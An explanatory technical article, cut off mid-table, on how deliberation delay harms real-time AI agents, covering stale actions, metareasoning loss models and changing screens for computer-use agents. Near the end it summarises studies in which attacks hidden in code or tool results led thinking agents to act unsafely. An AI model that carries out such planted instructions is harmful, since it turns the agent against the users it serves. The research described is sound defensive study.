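# Risks from Slow Deliberation in Real-Time AI Agents

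## How thinking time becomes a hazard

An AI agent is a program in which a model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as clicking a button, placing an order or turning a robot's wheels. Many agents deliberate, meaning that they reason, search or run simulations before committing to an action. Deliberation usually leads to a better choice, but it takes time. A theorem stays the same while an agent works on a proof, but pedestrians keep moving while an agent decides how to steer a delivery robot across a street. The risks of slow deliberation arise because the surroundings can change between the moment the agent last observes them and the moment its action takes effect.

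### The agent loop and where its time goes

Most language-model agents run in a loop. The software gathers an observation (a screenshot, a camera image, the text of an email) and adds it to the record of the task so far. The model reads the record, reasons, and writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a mouse click. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding agents up, explains that the loop is strictly serial because the tool cannot start until the model has finished writing its request, and the model cannot resume until the tool has returned a result.

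A model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it takes longer when it writes more. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each call took a fixed one second or so, plus about 19 milliseconds per token written, and the median call took 2.7 seconds for an answer of roughly 100 tokens. At that rate, a model that first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning would need about 40 seconds. Input length made no difference in the range Sreenivasa covered, but *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate desktops, found that reading a very long prompt can take longer than writing the output.

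Tools add their own delay. The simple web requests that Sreenivasa timed took about a second each, but some tool calls take far longer. On one web-research benchmark in *SPORK*, the median call took 1.2 seconds and the slowest five per cent took 70 seconds or more. Studies differ on whether the model or the tools account for most of the wait. In *JS²* (2026), a paper on scheduling model calls, the model's share of the running time ranged from 60 per cent in web search to nearly 100 per cent in short coding tasks. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools and their environments took the largest or joint-largest share in five of ten applications, and that an automated-research agent spent 90 per cent of its time running experiments. Much of the difference comes from what the tools do, since the small programs in the *JS²* coding tasks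 finish almost at once.

One decision often takes several calls. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, put the delay of a decision at roughly

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}})$$

where *N* is the number of calls and the terms in brackets are the model, tool and network time of each. On shared servers there is a queue as well. The measurements in *JS²* show the main delay within model calls shifting from writing tokens to queueing as more requests arrive at once, so an agent that answers in three seconds on a quiet night may take much longer when everybody else wants an answer too.

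Human approval is the least predictable source of delay. Many agents stop before a sensitive action and ask a person for permission, a control that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls runtime approval. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes one such system, designed to keep a session intact across "arbitrary approval delays". The person may answer within seconds or hours later, but the action is still based on what the agent saw before it asked.

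### Paused and running worlds

Whether any of this delay matters depends on what the surroundings do in the meantime. In a *paused world* the setting stays frozen until the agent's next action:

```
until the task ends:
    action = decide(observe(world))      # nothing moves until this returns
    advance(world, action)
```

In a *running world* the setting changes on its own schedule. If the agent has no decision ready when the next update comes, the update goes ahead with a default action:

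```
start decide(observe(world)) in the background
every INTERVAL seconds, until the task ends:
    if a decision is ready:
        action = that decision
    else:
        action = DEFAULT_ACTION
    advance(world, action)
    if no decision is in progress:
        start decide(observe(world)) in the background
```

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes both loops in much this form, following an earlier pair in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025). If the interval is one second and an agent needs three and a half seconds to decide, an agent that observes at time zero has nothing ready at seconds one, two and three, so the world advances three times under the default action. The agent's decision applies at second four, to a world three updates newer than the one it observed. If the interval is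 a minute, the same agent is ready every time, and the running world is, for practical purposes, a paused one.

Developers mostly train and test language-model agents in environments that pause while the agent thinks. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gaia2* that the environment in most agent benchmarks changes only when the agent acts, and Schneider and colleagues make the same point about training on coding, mathematics and computer use. This is harmless for much real work. Among the deployed systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the most common limit on response time was on the order of minutes, and only 5 of 20 detailed case studies needed real-time responses. But those figures describe how long users will wait, and the environment can change in the meantime, as when a colleague edits a shared file. Chang and colleagues also found that sessions in commercial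 use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps, which leaves time for an earlier observation to go out of date.

If an agent's surroundings will change while it thinks, a test that pauses them can pick the wrong agent. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, first with the game frozen during each response and then with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, a fast model that only scores ready-made choices, in five of the six frozen games. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, 2025) removes this distortion from a simulator by advancing it to account for the agent's thinking time. The number of frames to advance is the thinking time multiplied by the frame rate, rounded up, so four seconds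 of thought at 30 frames per second advances the simulator 120 frames.

### Age, staleness and defaults

Pan and colleagues separate two delays that are easy to run together. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's response. *Action age* is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect:

$$\text{latency} = t_{\text{response}} - t_{\text{observation}}, \qquad \text{action age} = t_{\text{effect}} - t_{\text{observation}}$$

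In the example above, the latency is 3.5 seconds and the action age is 4, because the finished decision had to wait for the next update. The gap can be wider on a robot, since Dong and colleagues measure from the moment the camera captures the image and so include the time spent on perception, communication and queueing.

A *stale action* is one that was right for the observed state but is wrong for the state in which it takes effect. Age alone doesn't make an action stale, since an instruction to rename a file may be as sound after an hour as it was at the start. But an action can also become stale in under a second. In one game of Snake that Pan and colleagues recorded, turning left was safe when the model observed the game. The model took 824 milliseconds to respond, and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved one square further down,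 where turning left led into a deadly obstacle.

The *default action* is what happens when the agent has not yet decided. For example, a robot stands still, a game character keeps running, or a heater stays on at its last setting. Every real-time environment has a default action, even if nobody chose it. Dong and colleagues note that what a robot does while its model reasons is "rarely specified". An *interim action* is a quick step that the agent or its designer picks to limit harm while deliberation continues, such as slowing down or taking a pan off the heat.

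*Time pressure* is how fast the world changes relative to how fast the agent reasons. Schneider and colleagues control it through the update interval, which they measure in tokens so that results do not depend on the hardware. A world that updates every 50 tokens puts eight times as much pressure on the agent as one that updates every 400. Doubling the model's writing speed reduces the pressure about as much as halving the speed of the world.

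### Three routes to harm

Suppose an assistant sees a free hour at three o'clock and spends two minutes working out whom to invite. Meanwhile, the user accepts another meeting for three. The assistant then sends the invitation, and the user has two meetings at once. The action has *landed on a changed state*. The observation's age matters here only because the calendar had more time to change, and checking it again just before sending would have revealed the conflict.

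*Gaia2* tests agents on a simulated smartphone, and the time they spend thinking counts against the clock. In one task, the agent messages the colleagues whom the user is about to meet, asks who is ordering the cab, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. If it orders much later, the cab may go to the right address but arrive too late to be useful, and checking the situation again would not fix that. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the strongest model overall, passed none of the timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay from thinking, it passed 34.4 per cent, so delay alone caused about a third of its failures.

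Suppose a washing-machine hose bursts and a household agent that controls the water valve spends five minutes reasoning about the cause. Its observation is still accurate after that time, and closing the valve is still correct. But *an existing harm continues* while the agent reasons, and at ten litres a minute, fifty litres end up on the floor. The agent can prevent most of this by closing the valve before working out what happened.

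A single delay can do harm in more than one of these ways. A robot that stops in a doorway to think may miss its chance to step aside, keep blocking the people behind it, and then move based on outdated information about the room.

### Failing by acting and failing by not acting

Schneider and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can lose Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic. In *failure by action*, the agent moves the frog in front of a car it could see coming. In *failure by inaction*, a car hits the frog as it sits in its lane while the agent is still reasoning. Failure by inaction cannot occur in a test that pauses the game while the agent reasons, however slow the agent is.

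Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, show why a single total is a poor guide. They had eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, steer a simulated robot through city streets, and they recorded collisions during reasoning separately from collisions during movement. On the hardest routes, letting the world run instead of pausing it left arrivals about the same (94.1 per cent against 91.3) but multiplied collisions by 12.3. About 84 per cent of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was reasoning. Then they raised the models' reasoning effort above the default setting:

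| Collisions per trip | Default effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| While moving | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| While reasoning | 34.3 | 56.1 |

More reasoning slightly reduced the robot's collisions while moving, but made it much less safe overall. Looking at either result alone would hide the other. The two kinds of failure are also hard to fix together, because choosing better moves takes more thought and shortening the robot's exposure takes less. Schneider and colleagues found that a cap on reasoning can replace one kind of failure with the other. Pedestrians in the simulation can walk into a stationary robot, so some of the collisions during reasoning might not count as the robot's fault on a real pavement.

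Stale actions are hard to place in this division. They are failures by action because the action does the damage, but the reasoning may have been sound for the state the agent observed. Better reasoning would not prevent them, but fresher information might. To distinguish stale actions from poor judgement, an evaluator needs the action age and the state the agent saw for each failure. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, collisions during movement roughly doubled when the world ran, from 3.3 to 6.4 per trip. Staleness would produce such an increase, but the models also received different instructions in the two conditions and chose shorter moves, so it may not be the whole explanation.

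Failures by inaction are easy to miss because a log of an agent's actions doesn't show the ones it had not yet taken. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording the delay directly. The evaluator records how long approval takes when a person must approve each action. If an agent hands over to a person, the evaluator also records how long it takes for that person to be competently in control, and which actions went ahead in the meantime.

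### Why agents deliberate anyway

Acting at once is no general cure. In *Gaia2*, moving GPT-5 from minimal to high reasoning effort raised its score on multi-step tasks from 31.9 to 69.2 per cent and on search tasks from 26.2 to 79.6, while its score on timed tasks fell from 5.2 to zero. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, varied the clock itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 100 small visual games to play with mouse and keyboard, at low and at very high reasoning effort, and changed only the speed at which the games ran:

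| Speed of the game | Passed, low effort | Passed, very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused during each decision | 58% | 75% |

The extra reasoning improved results by 17 percentage points when the game stood still, but by only one point when it ran at normal speed, because there was too little time for the reasoning to help.

Agents that act quickly but with poor judgement can also do badly. The fastest model that Pan and colleagues tested answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4 out of 100 in the running games. The highest-scoring model took more than three times as long and scored 16.6. Schneider and colleagues found that agents trained to reason against a clock matched or beat an agent trained to act without reasoning, even under the heaviest time pressure in the study.

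Deliberation is most justified before irreversible steps, such as a payment or a deletion. A wrong choice there may do far more harm than a half-minute wait, so systems like *SemaClaw* stop for permission before actions with serious consequences. Thinking longer can even reduce an agent's total exposure if each decision then achieves more. In the street simulation, a model called Inkling responded slowly but chose long moves and needed the fewest decisions per trip, and its collision count was comparable to that of much faster models. But the benefit of more thinking eventually runs out. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Claude Fable from medium to a higher setting, the robot's progress per decision rose 11 per cent, from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, while the time per response rose about ninefold, from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. That gain does not justify the wait on a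 crowded pavement, though on an empty one the wait would do little except slow the robot down.

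## Calculating when more thought stops paying

To judge whether a wait is worthwhile, a designer has to put better decisions and lost time on one scale. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald did this in 1991 with the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from further reasoning, minus the cost of the time the reasoning takes. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from their book, gives it in roughly this form:

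$$V(S) = E\,[\,U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\,] - TC(|S|)$$

Here *S* is a piece of reasoning, α is the action the agent would take now, and α with the subscript *S* is the action it would take after that reasoning. *U* measures how good an action's outcome is, and *TC* is the value lost to the time *S* takes. The agent should keep choosing the piece of reasoning with the highest value, and act as soon as none has a positive value.

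Suppose an agent estimates that plan A is worth 10 points and plan B is worth 8. A two-second simulation would determine B's actual value, which has a one-in-five chance of being 25 and is otherwise lower than A's. The simulation therefore has a one-in-five chance of changing the agent's choice and gaining 15 points, so its expected benefit is 3. If each second of delay loses 1 point, the simulation has a net value of 1 and the agent should run it. If each second loses 2 points, the net value is −1 and the agent should go ahead with plan A. Reasoning that could not change the choice would have no benefit, even if it made the agent much more certain.

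### Stopping before the answer is complete

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the same idea to intensive care. A 75-year-old patient suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is put on one she doesn't need, she may take a long time to come off it and could catch pneumonia in the meantime. If her lungs are failing and nobody treats her at once, her heart may stop. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of lung failure is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be.

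Their program calculated an upper and a lower bound on that probability and narrowed the gap as it ran. In a typical case, the gap halved about every 36 seconds on a 1980s computer. The program can stop once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, bounds of 0.5 and 0.75 are enough to recommend the ventilator, and finding the exact figure would only delay the recommendation. In sample cases, the program could stop well before it finished the calculation.

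An agent can stop deliberating early only if it has something to act on when it stops. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) coined the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can return an answer whenever it is interrupted, and returns better answers the longer it runs. In their example, a robot must identify objects on a conveyor belt before the objects reach the end. With an anytime algorithm, the robot has a reasonable guess ready even if the belt speeds up. If the procedure returns nothing until it finishes, the robot has only its default action when time runs out. A language model that writes its answer after its reasoning has the same weakness, unless the surrounding software can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer.

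### Plans that expire during planning

In the conveyor example, the deadline is the same whatever the robot decides. Often, though, each option has its own deadline, and time spent thinking about one leaves less for the others. *Situated Temporal Planning Using Deadline-aware Metareasoning* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2021) studies a planner with several half-finished plans and a single processor. The planner must divide its thinking time to maximize its chance of finishing at least one plan before that plan expires.

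A planner that considers only the next unit of thought can miss plans worth pursuing. In an example from Shperberg and colleagues, a plan needs either two or five units, with equal probability, and expires after two. Two units succeed half the time, but one achieves nothing, so this planner would never start. The researchers' method instead finds the block of time with the best return per unit for each plan. It then favours the plans that would lose most by waiting, so a plan that is about to expire comes before one with time to spare.

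The planner may also have to decide whether to keep searching for a lower-cost plan when it already has a usable one. *Trading Plan Cost for Timeliness in Situated Temporal Planning* (2020), by the same group, handles this by assigning a penalty to ending up with no plan. The planner should secure any plan it can if the penalty is high, but if it is low, the planner can wait for a low-cost plan and risk getting none.

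All of this work makes the agent finish a plan before it moves. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, let it start moving while it is still planning. Their example is a traveller who must reach an airport terminal in 30 minutes:

- A train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is a 20 per cent chance that the traveller then needs a ten-minute bus ride, which would make the trip too long. Working this out takes 8 minutes of planning.
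- Calling a taxi takes 2 minutes and the ride takes 20. Paying takes either 1 minute or 10, with equal probability, and 10 would be too long. Working this out takes either 4 or 8 minutes of planning, again with equal probability.

If the traveller must finish planning before acting, the train leaves before the train plan is ready. The traveller can then succeed only if the taxi plan is ready in 4 minutes and payment is quick, which has a probability of 0.25. A traveller who can act earlier can spend 4 minutes on the taxi plan, call a taxi if that succeeds, and otherwise board the train and finish planning on the way. This raises the probability of success to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

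The improvement comes with a risk, because boarding the train rules out the taxi. Elboher and colleagues point out that the traveller could get off and ride back, but would then have too little time left for the taxi ride.

### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

Choosing how long to think is a decision, and thinking about it takes time. An agent that wants to deliberate only for as long as it is worthwhile seems to need a second deliberation to decide how long the first should last, a third to decide how long the second should last, and so on. Philosophers call this the regress problem for theories of bounded rationality, and Thorstad (2022) is a recent attempt to solve it.

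Calculating the best thinking time can also take too long. Dividing time optimally among expiring plans is NP-hard, even when the planner knows every deadline, so exact solutions quickly become too slow as the number of plans grows. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) extends the airport problem to a planner that learns, as it works, how much longer its work will take. An exact solution could then need time exponential in the number of time steps, which is too slow for an agent that must act quickly. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied agents such as a drone, which gravity keeps pulling down while it thinks. They proved that choosing the best thinking time is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, but still found it impractical and used approximations.

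*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) begins with a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Making the program optimise its own deliberation before each move doesn't help much, because that problem is often harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian propose that the designer instead look for the best *program* for a given computer and environment. The designer does the slow analysis in advance, and the running agent follows a rule that takes little computation, without having to justify it each time.

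Some agents cannot decide in advance how long to think. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider how an agent should split limited resources between planning its reasoning and carrying it out. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, train a small network to set the search time. Running the network takes almost no time compared with the search itself, and a formula that takes microseconds to evaluate is faster still.

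### A simple loss model

Suppose that after *t* seconds of thought, an agent makes the wrong decision with probability

$$e(t) = e_1 + (e_0 - e_1)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where *e*₀ is the error rate if the agent acts at once and *e*₁ is the error that remains however long it thinks. The constant τ says how quickly thought helps. Every τ seconds, the part of the error that thought can remove shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was. If a wrong decision costs *W* and each second of delay costs *c*, the expected loss is

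$$L(t) = W\,e(t) + c\,t$$

At time *t*, further thought reduces the expected cost of error at a rate of (*W*(*e*₀ − *e*₁)/τ)·exp(−*t*/τ) per second, and it adds delay costs at a rate of *c*. The value of computation is positive while the first rate exceeds the second. The two are equal at

$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{W(e_0 - e_1)}{c\,\tau}$$

which is the best time to stop. If the formula gives a negative number, the agent should act at once.

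Realistic error rates are *e*₀ = 0.25 and *e*₁ = 0.01. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) reports similar rates for a language model that read corridor signs for a simulated robot. The other values, τ = 10 seconds and *W* = 1,000, are illustrative.

| Cost per second, *c* | Best thinking time | Error rate at that time | Expected loss at that time | Expected loss if the agent acts at once | Expected loss after 31.8 s |
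|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8 s | 2% | 52 | 250 | 52 |
| 10 | 8.8 s | 11% | 198 | 250 | 338 |
| 24 | 0 s | 25% | 250 | 250 | 783 |

When each second of delay adds 10 points of loss (*c* = 10), an agent should stop thinking at an error rate of 11 per cent, although another half-minute of thought would bring it close to 1 per cent. Thought reduces expected loss fastest at the start, by 24 points per second, so an agent should not think at all when *c* is 24 or more.

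The last column matters for agents with a fixed *reasoning budget*, meaning a cap on the tokens, search steps or seconds they may use before acting. A budget of 31.8 seconds is ideal when delay adds 1 per second to the loss (*c* = 1), but at *c* = 10 it is worse than acting without any thought. Thinking too little does less harm in this example. An agent that thinks for only 8.8 seconds at *c* = 1 has an expected loss of 119, which is 67 above the minimum, while one that thinks for 31.8 seconds at *c* = 10 has a loss 140 above the minimum.

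### High stakes and long thought

The best thinking time depends on *W* and *c* only through their ratio, so it stays the same when higher stakes double both. Suppose an agent that controls the water valve for one flat is put in charge of a block of fifty. A needless shut-off now cuts off fifty households, and a burst main does damage fifty times as fast. The expected loss is fifty times as large, but the agent should think for as long as before.

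High stakes justify longer thought only if they make a wrong decision worse relative to delay. If *W* alone grows tenfold, the best time in the example rises by τ ln 10, or about 23 seconds. If *c* alone grows tenfold, the best time falls by the same amount or to zero. Many high-stakes situations, such as a fire or a failing patient, raise both *W* and *c*, and some raise *c* more.

Faster reasoning can shorten or lengthen the best thinking time, depending on *c*. If τ is 5 seconds instead of 10, the best time at *c* = 1 falls from 31.8 seconds to 19.4, because the agent gets the same benefit sooner. At *c* = 24 it rises from zero to 3.5 seconds, because thinking now improves the decision fast enough to outweigh the delay.

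### When the decision may expire

A steady cost per second suits a leak, but other delays cost nothing until the chance disappears, as when somebody else books the last seat on a flight. Suppose that a decision is still usable after *t* seconds with probability exp(−λ*t*), which gives it an average life of 1/λ seconds. If missing the chance costs *M*, the expected loss is

$$L(t) = M\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}) + W\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e(t)$$

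and the best time to stop is

$$t^* = \tau \ln\frac{(e_0 - e_1)(1 + \lambda\tau)}{\lambda\tau\,(M/W - e_1)}$$

or zero if that is negative. If missing the chance is as bad as deciding wrongly, *M*/*W* is 1 and the size of the stakes drops out completely. With the same error rates and an average life of 100 seconds, the agent should think for 9.8 seconds. It then makes a correct decision in time 82 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent if it acts at once and 71 per cent if it thinks for 31.8 seconds. If the average life is below about 31 seconds, it should act at once.

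The best deliberation time changes when one mistake is worse than the other. If missing the chance is only a tenth as bad as a wrong decision, the best time rises from 9.8 seconds to 33.8. If missing it is less than a hundredth as bad, the formula has no solution and the agent should let the chance go, because even a fully considered act has a higher expected loss than doing nothing.

These figures assume that an expired decision simply fails. If a stale action goes through anyway, it may do at least as much damage as a wrong decision, and *M* should include that damage.

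### Which mistakes can be undone

The two costs depend heavily on whether anyone can repair the mistake afterwards. That gives four cases:

| | Lateness does no lasting harm | Lateness does lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A wrong act can be undone** | Sorting files into folders: act, look at the result and correct it | Closing a valve on a suspected leak: act early, think afterwards |
| **A wrong act cannot be undone** | Deleting an old backup: think for longer, ask someone, or decline | Putting the patient on a ventilator: estimate both costs and stop where they balance |

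Much work on agent safety concerns whether an action can be undone. Because later reasoning cannot repair an irreversible step, *POLAR* (2026), a safety system for agents that make payments and change bookings, blocks any tool call that cannot be acceptably reversed. It uses a hand-written record of which calls can reverse which others. In airline tasks, it raised the average score of four of the six agents tested.

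*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents the option of quitting a task that looks too dangerous. Across 12 models and 144 simulated scenarios, adding an instruction about quitting to the prompt made agents substantially safer. Quitting is a good choice when nothing gets worse in the meantime. But the paper's examples of risky situations include security incidents and volatile markets, where an intruder can keep going or a price can keep falling after the agent quits. In such cases, quitting means the default action takes effect, which may do the most harm.

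The ventilator case is the hardest because neither acting quickly nor waiting is safe. Sometimes the agent can avoid this dilemma by taking a smaller, reversible step that slows the harm, such as giving oxygen while it works out whether the patient needs more. Whether a step is reversible depends on timing as well as on the action itself, as in the example of the traveller on the train.

### Thinking about old data and waiting for new data

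An agent that pauses for 20 seconds may be reasoning about what it has already seen or waiting for new information. The delay does the same harm in both cases, but the benefits differ. More reasoning can reduce the error to *e*₁, the lowest the agent can reach with the information it has, while new information can lower *e*₁ itself.

Suppose a blurred camera image leaves an error of 10 per cent however long the agent thinks. With *W* = 1,000, the expected loss from error can't fall below 100. If a clear image arrives after 20 seconds and reduces the remaining error to 1 per cent, waiting reduces the expected loss from error by up to 90. Waiting is worthwhile if each second of delay adds a loss of 1, but not if it adds 10. The theory behind this calculation is older than the theory of the value of computation. *Selecting Computations* (2014) traces the idea of treating reasoning as a decision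 problem to a 1968 paper by Matheson, who borrowed from Howard's work on the value of information to a decision-maker. How long to keep watching for signs of trouble is a related question, and it matters most for incident response.

An agent's information can also go out of date while it reasons. Dean and Boddy describe a robot that takes its sensor readings once, at the start, and then works out how to respond to an event that it expects at a known time. Starting earlier gives the robot more time to think, but it must extrapolate further from its readings. The best starting time depends on how quickly more thinking improves the response and how quickly the readings go out of date.

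Language-model agents seem to lean towards the old data. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes agents choosing at every step between reasoning further about what might happen and acting to find out. The reasoning models in the study consistently favoured their own simulations over signals from the environment, which the paper defines as overthinking. It notes that unlimited computing time would not cure this, because the agent's picture of the world would still be incomplete. In the file-sorting case, the agent often learns more from a quick attempt than from another minute of thought.

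### Does error really fall with thought?

The loss model assumes that error falls smoothly as thought increases. Error often does fall when the world is paused. Aggarwal and Welleck's agents passed more of the frozen games at high effort, and Iqbal's robot entered far fewer closed corridors. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found the same for a safety decision. It scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long text, so the model had to combine them to understand the request. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b responded safely more often, especially when the text was long. The gains shrank as effort rose, which fits an error curve that flattens out.

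For other safety decisions the curve is almost flat. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined how a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses a harmful request. Once the first part of the reasoning was fixed, later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Passages that looked like careful thought about safety had very little influence on the final response. The difference may arise because a model can recognise a plainly harmful request almost at once but has to work to find one spread over many pages. If so, decisions about plainly harmful requests have a very short τ, and reasoning for more than a few sentences wastes time.

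Both of those studies measured refusals, which are only indirect evidence about agents that click, pay and delete. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four agents with thinking turned on and off, in three kinds of everyday service such as food delivery, while an attacker tried to make them do something unsafe. Thinking made all four more vulnerable to attacks hidden in their code or in the results their tools returned. Misleading material in the surroundings had a weaker effect, and thinking sometimes made the agents safer against it. *Risky-Bench* suggests that agents treat code and tool results as true. If so, thinking longer would help an agent carry out a planted instruction more competently, and error would rise with *t*.

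The direction can also depend on the model. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen-3 models' answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning made answers riskier in the smallest model, safer in mid-sized models, and riskier in the largest, apparently because the largest model's strong tendency to be helpful made its unsafe answers more practical. A designer who measured *e*(*t*) on one model could therefore get the direction wrong for another.

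*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows that longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Its tasks were designed to produce this effect, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so the result proves that such tasks exist but doesn't measure how common they are. On such tasks, the agent should stop reasoning early even if delay does no harm.

An average can hide these reversals. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four agent benchmarks and found that, at higher effort, models often had a higher overall success rate but failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. It recommends choosing an effort level based on evidence from the specific task. For the loss model, this means replacing the exponential curve with error rates measured at several budgets.

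In the same study, turning reasoning off did not reliably save money, because the agents took more steps to finish and had to reread a growing record at each one. Those extra steps also take time, so an agent that acts at once may still be slow to finish. A designer who sets the thinking time to zero in a real-time environment should therefore check how long the whole task takes.

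## Acting on a screen that has changed

An agent that operates a computer acts on its last observation of the screen, which may change in the several seconds before the agent clicks. A designer can shorten this delay by limiting the agent's thinking time, but can't eliminate it.

### From screenshot to click

Suppose an agent has to press a Submit button. The surrounding software takes a screenshot, and the model responds with an action, such as a left click 600 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 400 from the top. The software sends that click to the operating system, which delivers it to whatever is at that position when the click arrives. The software then waits briefly for the screen to respond and takes the next screenshot.

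Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed this step from capturing the screenshot to sending the action. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23, on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a virtual desktop. The sample is small and covers only one model on one machine. Treating each task as one data point gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 9 seconds for the average. Xu also recorded an average of 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page, and cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones. A gap of several seconds therefore seems typical, though the average could easily differ for another agent.

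Model calls take up almost all of that time. *OSWorld-Human* profiled two desktop agents and found that taking screenshots and carrying out actions each accounted for less than 2 per cent of the running time. Model calls also get slower as the record of the task grows, and late steps can take three times as long as early ones. An agent's clicks therefore tend to be based on older screenshots towards the end of a task, when it may be about to submit or pay.

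Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, note that current agents typically get one screenshot every three to five seconds and see nothing in between, so a message that appears and closes between two screenshots never reaches the model. Keeping the previous screenshot doesn't help. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a warning about mismatched settings that pops up between two observations. The agent can't fully reconstruct the warning from either one.

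An agent can reduce the number of gaps by taking several actions after each screenshot. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark of long professional tasks, treats the number of turns as the measure of efficiency that matters for interactive use, because each turn adds delay and another chance that the interface will change. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best score, 20.6 per cent, and took only about 103 turns per task because it put several actions into one turn. But all the actions in a batch rely on the same screenshot, which is older by the time the last one takes effect. Batching is safest on screens that change only when the agent acts.

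### One click, two meanings

Programmers call this kind of problem a race between *time of check* and *time of use*. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open a file, but by the time it opens the file by name, the name refers to a different file. What a point on a screen refers to can change in the same way, and so can what is at the place where a robot remembers seeing a cup.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, apply the idea to agents that use web browsers. They write *s* with the subscript *c* for the page when the agent checks it, and *s* with the subscript *u* for the page when the action reaches it. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to on page *s*. The agent is in trouble when

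$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

A clock ticking in the corner of the page meets the first condition but not the second, so the click is still valid. Jiang and colleagues found an example on the Forbes homepage that meets both. An advertisement loads late and covers part of the area where a reader would click to continue, so an agent that chose its click before the advertisement appeared can end up on the advertiser's site. Nobody planned this, and a person would notice the advertisement and close it.

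A refresh can also change the data behind a decision without changing the layout. For example, the Buy button may be in the same place, but the ticket now costs $700 instead of $500. Or the state that makes an action useful may expire, as when an agent enters a one-time code after it has expired. Expiry is harder to fix than the other two changes because checking the page again can't make an expired code work.

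Two agents with the same delay can also fail for different reasons. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) distinguishes when the agent commits to an action from when the application receives it. In two of the paper's test runs, a click arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation it was based on, just after the target notification had disappeared. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery would have helped. In the other, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the newest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed fresher screenshots. The two failures would look identical in a log that records only the total delay.

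### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb to test how agents cope with a changing screen. It is a set of nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is thinking, each with a simple instruction and an automatic test of the outcome. For example, the agent must buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, and it fails if it buys after the price rises to $700. The tasks are easy when the page doesn't change, so a failure points to the change as the cause.

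| Type of change | What happens while the agent thinks | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box covers the link to an article; a carousel moves on to the next advertisement; a late advertisement pushes a product down the page | 7 of 10 |
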